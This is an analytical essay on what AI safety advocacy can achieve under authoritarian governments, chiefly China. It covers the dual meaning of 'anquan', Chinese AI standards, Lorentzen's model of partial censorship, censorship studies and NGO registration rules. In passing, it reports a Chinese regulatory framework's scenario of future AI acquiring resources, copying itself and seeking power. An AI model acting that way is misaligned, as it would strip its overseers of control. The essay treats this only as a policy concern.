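# What AI safety advocacy can and cannot say in authoritarian political systems

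## Advocacy, authoritarian rule and the two meanings of AI safety

AI safety advocacy is the attempt to persuade governments and companies to guard against harm from artificial intelligence. Authoritarian political systems limit this advocacy by restricting speech and association, and they restrict some warnings more than others. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China and a professor at Tsinghua University, told an internet conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects public warnings from him and other senior scientists. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at the same university, raised a different concern, the state's control of people. She warned that big-data surveillance and a planned national internet identity would expand the state's hold on citizens'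 lives. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) recounts that the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

Most of the evidence on how AI advocacy fares under authoritarian governments comes from China, and it may not carry over to other countries.

### Advice, criticism and organising

An authoritarian system is one in which voters cannot remove those in power through free and fair elections. A one-party state is an authoritarian system in which a single party holds power by law or in practice. China and Vietnam are one-party states by law, since each country's constitution reserves leadership for its Communist Party. Ethiopia has allowed opposition parties, but in 2015 the ruling coalition and its allies won every seat in parliament.

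A non-governmental organisation (NGO) is a group outside the state that pursues a public purpose. A government-organised NGO has the same form, but the state founded it or runs it. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because an independent group may need a state sponsor to exist legally, and the staff of a government-organised one may sincerely want a policy changed. In October 2026 Civicus Monitor's *China*, part of a worldwide index of the freedom to organise, still rated the country's civic space as "closed". Protests happen, but the authorities quickly suppress them and have shut down groups that criticise them.

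Advocacy is any attempt to change what a government or company decides, from private advice to public protest. The risks to the advocate differ greatly along that range.

Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), gives advice in private. Such advice leaves little public trace, so outsiders can seldom tell what an adviser urged or whether it mattered. Advisers may also speak in public. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Xue appeared on a panel on existential risk from AI hosted by US senator Bernie Sanders, and Chinese websites carried a prominent commentary on it.

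The Ministry of Public Security and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the draft rules for the national internet identity in July 2024 and invited comments until 25 August. Caixin Global's *China's Digital ID Proposal Sparks Debate About Privacy and Security* (2024) reported that lawyers and the wider public were arguing over whether the plan would do more harm than good. Bloomberg's *China's Proposed Digital ID System Stokes Fears of Overreach* (2024) quoted one lawyer, Du Zhaoyong, who wrote that it would have a "destructive" effect on the free flow of information. Lao's post on the plan was part of this debate and disappeared within days, so the official invitation to comment did not protect everyone who responded to it.

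Collective action means people acting together, as in a protest, a strike or an independent organisation. In 2019 the civil rights activists Xu Zhiyong and Ding Jiaxi held an informal gathering of activists in the Chinese city of Xiamen. ChinaFile's *'They Are Men Who Acted out of Conscience'* (2023) reports that in April 2023 a court sentenced them to fourteen and twelve years in prison for "subverting state power". The case shows that a court can treat a private meeting as subversion, but it is poor evidence of what would happen to a dozen engineers who met to discuss model testing, because both men had been in prison before and their cause was political from the start.

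### What anquan covers

English has separate words for "safety" and "security", but everyday Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. In *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), Zhao (2026) describes the problems this causes engineers. In engineering, safety concerns the unintended harm a system may do to the people and things around it, while security concerns the harm that attackers, thieves or disloyal insiders may do to the system. Zhao's example is a car that relies on software to see the road. The software may misjudge a scene even though no part has broken, which is a safety risk, or someone may break into it remotely, which is a security risk. A Chinese engineer would write "*anquan* risk" for both. The English phrase "safety-security co-assurance", meaning joint methods for checking the two properties, becomes something like "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance"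 in Chinese. Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保) for security.

Zhao writes for engineers, but officials use *anquan* more broadly. They speak of *gonggong anquan* (public safety), *guojia anquan* (national security) and *zhengzhi anquan* (political security), which means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. "AI *anquan*" can therefore cover a model that escapes its operators' control, a chatbot that leaks personal data, and an answer about Taiwan that contradicts the Party.

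All three appear in documents from the same regulator. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration oversaw a framework that includes a scenario in which future AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, analysed the regulator's standard for generative AI services in July 2025, before it took effect that November. By contrast, the standard's list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they must update at least once a month. A set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the standard helped to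 write, treats the advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

The rules also cover training data. Developers must discard any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable information", according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). Yet some of the listed risks would be familiar to any foreign regulator. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated an earlier version of the rules, highlights algorithmic bias, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement.

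These sources translate the same Chinese word into English in three ways. CSET's translators write "safety risks", Ryan and colleagues call the standard "Basic Security Requirements", and Colville, more cautiously, uses "Safety and Security Risks".

AI safety thus has two broad meanings in Chinese policy: preventing AI from harming people and preventing it from harming the Party's rule. Analysts disagree about how much the policy is concerned with harm to people. Ryan and colleagues hold that the Chinese conception serves state stability and not the protection of users. That goes too far, given the entries on bias and personal data and the regulator's own scenario of runaway AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, by contrast saw a "surprising consensus" with foreign developers in a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville replied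 that ten of those companies had helped with the standard, and that the signatories knew what it would require.

Colville's evidence is consistent with a sincere pledge, since a company can test a model both for help with weapons and for deviations from the official line on Taiwan, and call both *anquan* work. But a foreign partner can learn very little from a shared commitment to "AI safety" until both sides have compared their tests. The vagueness probably helps advocates inside China. A scientist can ask for more spending on AI *anquan* without choosing between the meanings, and an official can agree without appearing to take up a foreign cause. However, some of the money may go to better censorship.

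### Five agendas

Technical evaluation means testing an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, with much of the best Chinese work on dangerous capabilities. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments. But testing a system with the 2,000-question bank is evaluation too, so an advocate who wins "more testing" may get more of that or more testing for dangerous capabilities.

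Concern about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, has reached the top of the Chinese state. The Straits Times quotes Xi Jinping as saying in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for slower development (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

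Capacity building covers the training, funding and institutions that help people or countries develop, use and govern AI. It conflicts with few of the government's own aims because its goal is more AI, shared more widely. It also fits the campaign on AI governance that Chinese diplomats have taken to the United Nations. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat that campaign as a challenge to the United States.

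Accountability is the power of people outside an institution to demand reasons from it and impose consequences. One of Wang's examples is American parents suing chatbot makers over their children's suicides. A one-party state can tolerate some accountability for companies, but accountability for the state itself would require the Party to answer to somebody it does not control.

Surveillance critique is criticism of using AI to watch, identify or rank people, especially by the state. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told Bloomberg that China's privacy rules usually protect people from companies and from one another, but seldom from the government. Under the internet identity plan, companies would learn less about their users, while the government would keep its access. Critics of companies that collect a lot of data therefore have much more official policy to quote in support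 than critics of the police do.

Any of these agendas can lead to calls to slow AI development, though such calls follow most naturally from fear of losing control. Independent organising carries its own dangers, whichever agenda it serves.

Chinese media can pass on a text's warnings about AI while leaving out its politics. The AI Frontiers article draws on more than 60 mainland media items about four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries conveyed the essays' warnings urgently and credibly, but often avoided US-Chinese competition and the Party's control. Coverage of four essays is a narrow sample, and it doesn't show whether censors removed the missing passages or editors censored themselves for fear of punishment.

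### Pollution and disease as a guide to AI

AI safety is too new a cause in these countries to have much of a record. In China, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), it began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and the wider AI community changed how it discussed the subject only in the two years or so before August 2024. Environmental and health groups have a much longer history, and scholars have followed them in China, Vietnam and Ethiopia long enough to compare what the groups asked for with what they got.

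Smog and epidemics resemble AI risk in politically important ways. A government has its own reasons to prevent them but may lack the knowledge to do so alone, which gives outside experts a chance to contribute. They tend to lose that chance when an honest account of what went wrong implicates officials. Ma Jun, one of China's best-known environmental activists, says in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Ma Jun*) that early experiments with publishing air quality data in real time helped make officials more open about greenhouse gas emissions. He also says that companies still disclose too little and that outsiders need a larger role in climate work. Ma has an interest in the success of a method he promotes, so his account needs checking against independent studies.

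*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) offers a rival explanation for China's shift on climate. China long resisted foreign pressure on the issue, and some commentators there called it a Western plot to hold the country back. In Chan's account, this changed when twelve government agencies published a four-year study in 2006, which found that warming already threatened China's food supply. Chan wants Chinese policymakers to come to see AI safety as a domestic priority in the same way. If he is right about climate, the state largely persuaded itself, and campaigners may deserve less credit than they claim.

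AI may also differ from pollution and disease in four respects, which do not all push in the same direction.

AI is a strategic technology for China. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 Xi called for national resources to speed the use of AI across the economy, as Wang notes. Advocacy that would slow the country's progress in AI has to overcome that commitment, so the record of environmental advocacy may make its chances look better than they are. The difference is one of degree, however, because coal-fired growth was also a national priority, in decades when peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent.

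China's AI safety experts are few and well connected. The Carnegie Endowment names three policy entrepreneurs, people who use their reputation and contacts to get the government to adopt an idea: Xue Lan; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Few HIV patients' groups could match that access, so the older cases may understate the prospects for advocacy on loss of control. The same closeness to government could hinder advocacy on surveillance, since people with this much standing have a great deal to lose.

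AI has few organised victims. Residents near a chemical plant know who their neighbours are and what they are breathing, but people refused a loan or put on a watch list by an algorithm may never learn of it, and nobody has yet suffered a catastrophe from loss of control. The Chinese state has also kept victims from organising. Wang attributes their silence to the destruction of independent NGOs, the imprisonment of human rights lawyers and the suppression of labour activists since Xi took power in 2012. Chinese users do complain online about fraud and lost jobs, but they have no independent unions or digital rights groups to turn those complaints into pressure.

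Finally, the state is a major user of surveillance AI. Ryan and colleagues describe its use in policing, courts, prisons and online censorship, and Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) adds Hong Kong's plan for an AI-powered "City Brain". A campaigner against a polluting factory can sometimes appeal to a ministry against the local officials who protect it, but with police surveillance the same state buys, operates and regulates the technology. Activists also have to find one another, communicate and act together, and AI surveillance makes each of those steps easier for the police to see.

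## Why rulers tolerate some criticism and what censors delete

The government of a large country depends on local officials and companies that it cannot watch directly. In a democracy, reporters, courts and opposition parties expose much of what those officials and companies would like to hide. An authoritarian government can let reporters expose some of it too, but it then risks showing readers with grievances of their own how many people share their anger, since they can work this out from enough reports of stolen funds or poisoned rivers.

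Using a formal model, the political scientist Peter Lorentzen concludes in *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) that under some conditions an authoritarian government does best to permit investigative reporting on low-ranking officials and to adjust how much it permits as social tension changes. An early draft, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009), gives the full reasoning.

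### What readers infer when the reports stop

The players are a central government, many local officials, and many communities, each under one official. Reporters have no strategy and publish every local grievance until the government stops them.

The government first sets a limit on bad news, a wage for officials, and a punishment for any official whose community appears in a bad report. Each official then decides whether to steal if the chance arises. Next, luck determines conditions in the country, such as growth and inequality. A community is more likely to fare badly when those conditions are poor or its own official is dishonest. The press reports on communities that fare badly, up to the limit, and the government punishes the officials of the communities reported on. Finally, each community decides whether to revolt.

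Call the share of discontented communities *D* and the limit *L*. The published share is the smaller of the two. If it is below *L*, readers know *D* exactly. If the reports stop at *L*, readers know only that *D* is at least that high. A discontented community revolts when

(expected chance that a revolt succeeds, given the news and its own misfortune) > *q*

where *q* is the value of its present life, on a scale where a successful revolt is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. The chance of success rises with the share of communities that join, and Lorentzen assumes that if revolt is worthwhile, all the discontented join.

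Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a country has 100 districts, the chance of success equals the share of districts that revolt, and *q* is 0.7. A discontented district then revolts only if it expects more than 70 districts to be discontented. Suppose also that the number of discontented districts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 under corrupt officials, and anything from 0 to 90 under honest ones, who prevent a tenth of all discontent.

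Under full reporting, people revolt whenever the count passes 70, which happens 22 per cent of the time. On average, 80 districts then join, so the government falls about 18 per cent of the time.

Suppose the government stops the reports at 45. A discontented district that sees 45 reports has to estimate the true number, which lies between 45 and 90. It weights each possible number in proportion to its size, because its own misfortune is more likely when misfortune is common. Its estimate is ⅔ × (90³ − 45³) ÷ (90² − 45²) = 70. That is just too low to justify a revolt, so the district stays at home even if the true number is 85.

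A limit of 60 would be worse than no limit. When the reports stop at 60, the same formula gives an estimate of 76, and the discontented revolt. They do so even if the true number is 65, although full reporting of that number would have prevented a revolt.

| Policy | 30 districts discontented | 65 discontented | 85 discontented | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reporting | Calm | Calm | Revolt | Honest |
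| Reports stop at 60 | Calm | Revolt | Revolt | Honest |
| Reports stop at 45 | Calm | Calm | Calm | Honest |
| No reports | Calm | Calm | Calm | Corrupt |

Complete silence also keeps the peace in this example, but officials steal when they don't fear exposure. Partial reporting is therefore better for the rulers than silence if the damage from corruption exceeds the cost of deterring theft plus the pay the government saves by employing people who expect to steal.

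Rulers do better under partial reporting than full reporting when they have a lot to lose. If they value staying in power at 100, they lose about 18 on average from full reporting in this example. Full reporting also makes officials easier to control, because more frequent exposure lets rulers deter theft with lighter punishments. Rulers would accept full reporting only if that benefit were worth more than 18 to them.

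If discontent spreads to more districts while the limit stays at 45, the press covers all of the trouble at 45 districts but only half at 90. If discontent deepens, the safe limit falls. For example, if life in the discontented districts gets worse and *q* drops from 0.7 to 0.65, the highest safe limit drops from 45 to 30. Complete silence no longer works, because with corrupt officials a discontented district that reads no bad news would still expect 67 districts to be discontented. When *q* reaches 0.6, the safe limit is zero. If *q* is any lower, people revolt whenever the government cuts the reports short, and only full reporting could keep them at home in good times.

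A limit on reports keeps the government, as well as the public, from learning how widespread discontent is, and from identifying the remaining officials who failed. The limit also works only if reporters are kept to local stories, because readers could learn *D* directly from a reliable account of the whole country.

### How well the model fits the Chinese press

According to Lorentzen, Chinese journalists in the 2000s understood that investigations should target only "low level officials and solvable problems". Within those bounds they exposed slave labour at brick kilns in Shanxi province in 2007, and in 2008 they asked why so many schools had collapsed in the Sichuan earthquake. Both times the Central Propaganda Department, the Party body that directs the media, let the reporting run for a while and then told journalists to unite behind the authorities. Producers of an investigative programme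 on state television reportedly had a quota for negative stories.

Officials sometimes open a subject and later close it, and Lorentzen reasonably argues that a fixed list of sensitive subjects, though a simpler explanation, would not account for this. But an editor he interviewed said that the longer reporters stay with a story, the more they move from the facts to the causes. That reason for closing a subject has little to do with counting grievances, so the Chinese evidence supports the idea of a moving limit better than it supports the precise reasoning about revolt.

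The model also treats the state as a single censor, but in China both central and provincial authorities censor the press. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, studied 1,403 secret directives from propaganda authorities and found that central authorities mostly tried to protect political stability, while provincial ones tended to hide bad news about their own areas. Provincial censors were therefore suppressing information that, in Lorentzen's account, the central authorities want from the press.

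Tai also found that over the years the authorities banned fewer reports and more often told editors how to cover a story. This shift need not mean greater openness. Talgatova (2026) argues that censorship and propaganda both serve to keep the public from forming an accurate picture of events.

In an extension of the model, Lorentzen finds that a government may allow the media less freedom when more information is outside its control, for instance because of the internet. The likely reason is that such leaks raise readers' estimates of discontent, so it takes less bad news in the newspapers to make them revolt.

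Under this model, rulers are more likely to tolerate reports about one company's faulty chatbot, because regulators can punish the company and have the chatbot fixed. A national count of AI accidents would be more sensitive, because readers could use it to judge the government's whole policy.

### When organisations are useful to officials

Organised groups can also give a government information and run services. But their members, contacts and experience of working together would help them organise a protest.

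*Let Many Civil Societies Bloom* (Teets 2013) describes "consultative authoritarianism" in China, in which civil society groups run their own projects and advise on policy while the state steers them with rewards and penalties and seldom takes direct charge. Teets attributes this arrangement to local officials' need for money and promotion. Local governments accounted for about 70 per cent of public spending, including most spending on health care, schooling and welfare, but lacked the revenue to cover it. Their officials won promotion partly by providing these services. NGOs offered them foreign grants and new ideas, and officials told Teets that they could close a project that seemed likely to cause unrest.

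One example is Shining Stone Community Action, a Beijing group that trains officials and residents to plan local services together. It first registered as a consulting company because it had trouble getting permission to register as an NGO. In 2007 it began work with a sub-district office responsible for 110,000 registered residents and 20,000 migrant workers. Residents and officials chose projects such as a training centre for domestic helpers. A district official who worked with the group won an award for innovation, and in 2009 the authorities let it register as a non-profit organisation.

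Oxfam's experience in the same city shows how officials apply the penalties. The charity ran poverty programmes with several local governments and met little resistance until it tried to bring student volunteers together with migrant workers. Unemployment was high in both groups, and officials feared what the two groups might do together. The Ministry of Education told Beijing's universities to stop working with Oxfam, which lost its volunteers and closed that programme. Oxfam's other poverty work continued, including work with migrants.

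Teets (2014), in *Civil Society in China*, lists much harsher penalties, including tax fraud charges, long police interrogations and, at the extreme, arrests. If her account is right, officials will usually stop an activity before they resort to destroying the group behind it, and groups will learn to offer expertise rather than mobilise people. An AI safety group could then expect officials to be more receptive to it training regulators than to it connecting, for example, programmers with delivery workers.

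Teets did her interviews between 2006 and 2010, and she expected Beijing's looser registration rules to spread across the country. Scholars have since disagreed about how much of the arrangement remains under Xi Jinping. *Will There Be a Civil Society in the Xi Jinping Era?* (2021) cites some who see the harshest crackdown since 1989 and others, including Teets, who still see a relationship that both sides negotiate. Each description could be true of different groups, since the police treat a charity for the elderly differently from a legal aid office.

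Many groups survive without legal status. Spires (2011), in *Contingent Symbiosis and Civil Society in an Authoritarian State*, argues that they do so through a bargain with particular officials. The group meets a need that might otherwise turn people against the state, and it makes no democratic demands. The official takes credit for the good work and avoids blame if something goes wrong. Spires adds that the state must be fragmented and censorship must keep information local, so that one office can tolerate what another would forbid.

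This bargain is more fragile than the partnership that Teets describes. A group could lose its protection when its patron changes jobs, or when news of a problem reaches the patron's superiors. The bargain also suits a clinic in one county better than a group that publishes tests of an AI model used throughout China, because the group's work cannot stay local.

Disagreements inside the state can help more ambitious advocates. Political scientists use the term "fragmented authoritarianism" for a system in which ministries, provinces and state companies bargain over policy and can obstruct one another. In a 2009 article on what he called "fragmented authoritarianism 2.0", Andrew Mertha argued that journalists, NGOs and officials from other policy areas had learned to join this bargaining. Teets cites him to support the point that Chinese groups now help make policy as well as carry it out.

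Mertha argues that advocates do best when a government agency already shares their goal but lacks the evidence or public support to achieve it. Environment officials, for example, have had reason to welcome independent pollution data that embarrassed local governments. Advocates do badly when agencies agree or the top leaders have already decided the matter. The same organisation may therefore succeed on one issue and fail on another.

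### What censors delete

Social media provide much more evidence of official tolerance, because researchers can record a post and check later whether it is still there. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, used this method to compare two explanations of Chinese censorship. The first is that censors remove criticism of the state. The second is that they remove posts about events that bring people together outside the government's control, whatever opinion the posts express.

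The team downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. From nearly 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, they drew 127,283 at random to study. Censors had deleted about 13 per cent of posts, most of them within a day. A topic's political sensitivity affected the deletion rate less than the researchers had expected. Censors removed 24 per cent of posts on the topics the team had rated most sensitive in advance, and 16 per cent on those rated least sensitive.

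Online discussion tends to come in bursts. The researchers found 87 of them, identified the event behind each and sorted the events into five types. An event counted as collective action if it involved a protest or organised crowd offline, people who had organised one before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests in the past. For each burst, they took the percentage of posts deleted during it and subtracted the percentage deleted on the same topic at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for collective action, −1 for government policy and −4 for other news. The other two types were pornography and criticism of the censors, who deleted both at a high rate all the time.

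Whether a post supported or attacked the state made no measurable difference to whether censors deleted it. They deleted about 80 per cent of both kinds of post on three collective action events, among them the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, and about 10 per cent of both kinds on the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. Censors left up a post that called the city government of Yulin shameless and said that its officials all kept mistresses, but deleted one that condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou and praised the state's compensation for demolished homes.

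Official approval did not protect an organiser either. Chen Fei, an environmental activist in Wenzhou, had the central government's support for a lottery to fund local environmental protection. He had also founded an NGO with more than 400 members. Censors deleted all the posts on a local website that supported him. The researchers thought this was probably because of his record as an organiser.

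The study could not detect posts that websites blocked before publication. For a follow-up experiment, *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote each post from scratch to resemble what people were already posting. The researchers assigned posts to accounts at random, varying the event and whether the writer sided with the government.

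Writing about a collective action event, such as a village protest over land in Fujian province, raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or opposed the government had no consistent effect. Censors also allowed posts that criticised top leaders, and posts about Tibet and Xinjiang when no collective action was under way there.

The experiment also showed how much the earlier study had missed. Two-thirds of the sites held at least some posts for review. They held 40 per cent of submissions, and 63 per cent of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were lost at this stage. The keyword filters worked badly, catching slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it. Human censors later corrected many of the errors.

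King and colleagues explain the tolerance of criticism much as Lorentzen does. The central government can learn from angry posts which local leaders are corrupt or incompetent, and replace them before the anger spreads. Pan and Chen likewise describe a view among scholars that autocrats can find and punish misconduct by reading citizens' online complaints.

### How much of the finding survives

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) objected in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns inviting the public to criticise policy proposals. The study counted this invited criticism together with unsolicited criticism, although a government has an obvious reason to leave invited criticism online. After reanalysing the data and examining censorship directives, they concluded that only "a more conservative version" of the original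 thesis was justified.

The objection concerns the tolerance of criticism and does little to weaken the finding about collective action, because an invitation to comment on a draft law cannot explain why censors deleted praise of the government during a riot. The objection is also weaker against the experiment, whose comparison topics included a stock market crash and the investigation of a vice governor of Sichuan. Neither looks like a request for public comment. But the broad claim that criticism has no effect on the chance of deletion no longer holds.

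In *Dilemma of Criticism*, which draws on about 60 media professionals, Shao (2018) instead argues that censors block challenges to the Party's right to rule and tolerate complaints about how well it governs. Shao notes that censors remove some posts that could not lead to any gathering and leave up others that plainly could. This distinction helps explain why censors deleted Lao Dongyan's post on the national internet identity, which called for no protest. She had questioned how much power the state should have over citizens, which is closer to challenging the Party's right to rule than to complaining about poor service. But King and colleagues found an undeleted post that accused the Party of breaking its promise of democracy and mentioned the Tiananmen crackdown, so Shao's distinction has exceptions too.

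The posts that King and colleagues studied date from 2011 to 2013, and censorship has changed since. Around the 2017 Party congress, the messaging app WeChat blocked combinations of keywords about Xi Jinping at higher rates than other content. China's current rules for generative AI also treat some political content as a risk, whether or not it could lead to collective action. The finding that censors delete posts about collective action is still the best measured fact about Chinese censorship, and anyone who hopes to organise AI researchers should take it seriously. Anyone planning to publish criticism has less reason to rely on the finding that censors tolerate it.

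### Vague limits and self-censorship

Deletion rates cover only what people were willing to write. King and colleagues acknowledge that their data miss self-censorship, as well as the threats and arrests that encourage it. If censors delete few posts on a subject, they may not mind people discussing it, or the people with the most damaging things to say about it may have kept quiet.

Vague rules encourage that silence. A writer who doesn't know exactly where the limit is has to weigh the modest benefit of publishing against a small chance of losing a career, and will usually stop well short of it. To learn how website companies deal with this uncertainty, King and colleagues set up their own social media site in China and asked their software supplier how to keep it within the rules. The supplier advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. People in the industry were very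 unsure what the government required, especially at smaller firms with few official connections. The researchers suggest that the vagueness may be partly deliberate, because it is easier to keep people away from a limit when they don't know exactly where it is.

A ruling party can also control newspapers through appointments. The American Interest's *Full Court Press* (2008) described a system in which the Party selects key media staff and editors shape stories to suit it long before publication, so open censorship is seldom necessary.

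*Amplifying Silence*, a 2012 study of Chinese lawyers and journalists by Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid, examined how professionals decide what is safe. Stern and Hassid estimated that the state punished far fewer than 1 per cent of the people in these professions, and asked what kept the rest in line. Part of their answer was "control parables", stories that colleagues tell one another about someone who went too far and suffered for it. Because officials rarely explain a punishment, the tellers supply their own reason for it and a rule for avoiding the same fate. A single case can therefore restrain thousands of people whom no official has warned.

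People may draw stricter rules from such stories than the state intended. An AI researcher who hears that Lao lost her account might conclude that the internet identity is off limits, or surveillance in general, or any comment on a draft regulation. Some people instead take the same stories as a guide to what is still possible and push a little further, but Stern and Hassid thought the stories reinforced the limits for most listeners.

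The documentary *Under the Dome* shows how quickly official tolerance can end. Chai Jing, a former reporter for state television, released it online on 28 February 2015. In it she explained the causes of China's smog, blamed weak enforcement and the influence of state oil companies over fuel standards, and urged viewers to report polluters to an official hotline. The website of *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, carried the film, and the new environment minister, Chen Jining, praised it. It drew more than 100 million views within days. About a week after the release, while the national legislature was in session, Chinese video sites removed it.

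Mertha's argument accounts well for the film's welcome, since the film strengthened a weak ministry against powerful companies. Its removal is harder to explain. The removal fits Lorentzen's moving limit, because a vast audience was learning all at once how many others shared its anger. It fits Shao's boundary less well, since Chai asked the state to enforce its own laws and did not question its right to rule. It also does not match the definition of collective action that King and colleagues used, because the film had led to no protest and Chai had no record of organising one. Censors may well have feared, though, that such a large audience would produce a protest. The timing, during the legislature's annual session, may have mattered as much as the content. The authorities gave no public explanation, so anyone planning a similar film has had to guess why this one was removed.

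## Registration rules, foreign money and prosecution

Chai Jing could make a film about smog without founding an organisation, but people who want to employ staff, raise money and work on a problem for years usually need a legal entity. In China they need an official's consent to set one up, so officials can decide which causes get one before anyone publishes anything.

### Finding a sponsor and registering

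Chinese law recognises three kinds of NGO: membership associations, service organisations and foundations. Each group normally answers to a civil affairs office, which registers it, and a supervisory unit, the state body that sponsors it and oversees its work. An environmental group would usually seek sponsorship from the environment ministry or a local environment bureau.

An NGO in China has to find a sponsor before it can register. The sponsor takes responsibility for the group and may refuse. In the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024), NGOs describe finding a willing sponsor as by far the hardest part of registration. Kang and Han's *Graduated Controls* (2008) describes a Beijing research institute that approached at least seven bodies, including the national education commission, the women's federation and two federations for disabled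 people. None was interested, so the institute registered as a business, even though nobody had forbidden its subject.

A group with a sponsor then submits its name, address, charter, staff list and proof of funds to the civil affairs office. A membership association needs at least 50 individual members or 30 member organisations. If it works nationwide, it needs more capital, comes under the ministry in Beijing and cannot open regional branches. The rules therefore favour local work such as river clean-ups over research on AI models that people use nationwide.

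Registered organizations must also set up a Communist Party group, though practice varies. For *Ten Years After the Charity Law*, Wu (2026) interviewed 37 people from 30 grassroots NGOs in the Pearl River Delta in 2021 and 2022, and found that some of the NGOs had almost no Party activity.

In 2018 the Ministry of Civil Affairs published a draft regulation that would have let four kinds of group register without a supervisory unit. One of the four was science and technology organisations, which might have included an AI safety institute. The government never adopted the draft. The ministry left it off its agenda again in June 2026, which ICNL takes as a sign that the draft is no longer a priority. The ministry seems to have returned to revising the rules for each kind of NGO separately. ICNL lists a revision of the regulation on membership associations in March 2026.

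Many groups have avoided the problem by registering as companies, attaching themselves to a university or not registering at all. Chinese AI safety groups also tend to work from companies, universities and state laboratories. For years officials mostly tolerated unregistered groups, but between 2018 and 2023 the government ran three national campaigns against "illegal social organisations". Wu reports that the first penalised more than 14,000 of them. A 2021 notice forbade public and private bodies to associate with NGOs that had not complied with the law, and measures issued in 2025 made the campaigns routine work for civil affairs offices. The main targets included groups that called themselves NGOs without registering as NGOs, so a research group with a business licence is probably safer if it calls itself a company.

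The number of registered NGOs fell from about 891,000 at the end of 2022 to 865,000 at the end of 2025. Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal guides, reports that the groups that closed in 2025 were mainly ones with unstable funding. The state controls much of the funding, so the reasons for these closures may not be purely financial.

### Raising money and reporting foreign contacts

A registered NGO also needs a fundraising certificate before it can ask the public for donations. Only a group with the separate status of "charitable organisation" can obtain one, after at least a year. Fewer than 2 per cent of registered NGOs have that status. The others can appeal for money through a foundation that holds a certificate, on state-approved websites. Wu found that groups had to remove politically sensitive language from these appeals, and that the police pressed some foundations to drop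 particular partners.

Chinese groups could once get around these limits with foreign grants, but since 2017 the authorities have decided in advance which groups may receive them. One rights group in Wu's study expected the authorities to reject its foreign donors, so it closed when its savings ran out. In 2020 a local government refused a foreign-funded project that had operated for years, leaving several groups that depended on it suddenly short of money.

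Since September 2024, charitable organisations in China have also had to disclose in their annual reports any cooperation with foreign organisations or individuals, even when no money is involved. The law does not define "cooperation", so a cautious director might list a joint paper or a place on a foreign advisory board. According to ICNL, Chinese NGOs must also report international contacts more generally, and seek approval for visits, joint projects and foreign donations. Members of an international AI safety coalition should therefore assume that Chinese officials will learn about any work they do with a Chinese NGO.

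### Why some groups get more freedom than others

Officials apply all these rules unevenly. Kang and Han argue that how officials treat a group depends on its capacity to organise people and on the services it provides. They call this "graduated controls".

One study examined 18 organisations, most of them in Beijing. It looked at whether the state permitted each one to exist, who supervised it, who made its main decisions, who controlled its money and staff, and who directed its daily work. It found five grades of control.

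| Organisations | What the state did | Kang and Han's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Movements openly opposed to the state, such as Falun Gong | Banned them | Direct political challenge |
| Trade unions and residents' committees | Founded them and ran them | Strong capacity to organise people |
| Churches | Admitted them to an official church and approved their activities in advance | Strong capacity to organise people |
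| Business associations and government-organised NGOs | Encouraged and often funded them | Little threat, useful services |
| Grassroots NGOs and hobby clubs | Mostly left them alone | Little threat, less important services |

One of the churches held a meeting for Christian students in 2003. The district religious affairs bureau had approved the meeting, but the city bureau had not heard about it and broke it up. City officials accused the church leaders of "competing for talent" with the Party. Like Oxfam when it tried to bring students and migrant workers together, the church was an approved group that had gathered people the Party wanted for itself.

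The theory is hard to test because Kang and Han do not measure a group's capacity separately from how the state treats it, so it could explain almost any treatment after the fact. For example, early in the article they describe business associations as strongly capable of collective action, but in their summary they say the state supports these associations because they are weak.

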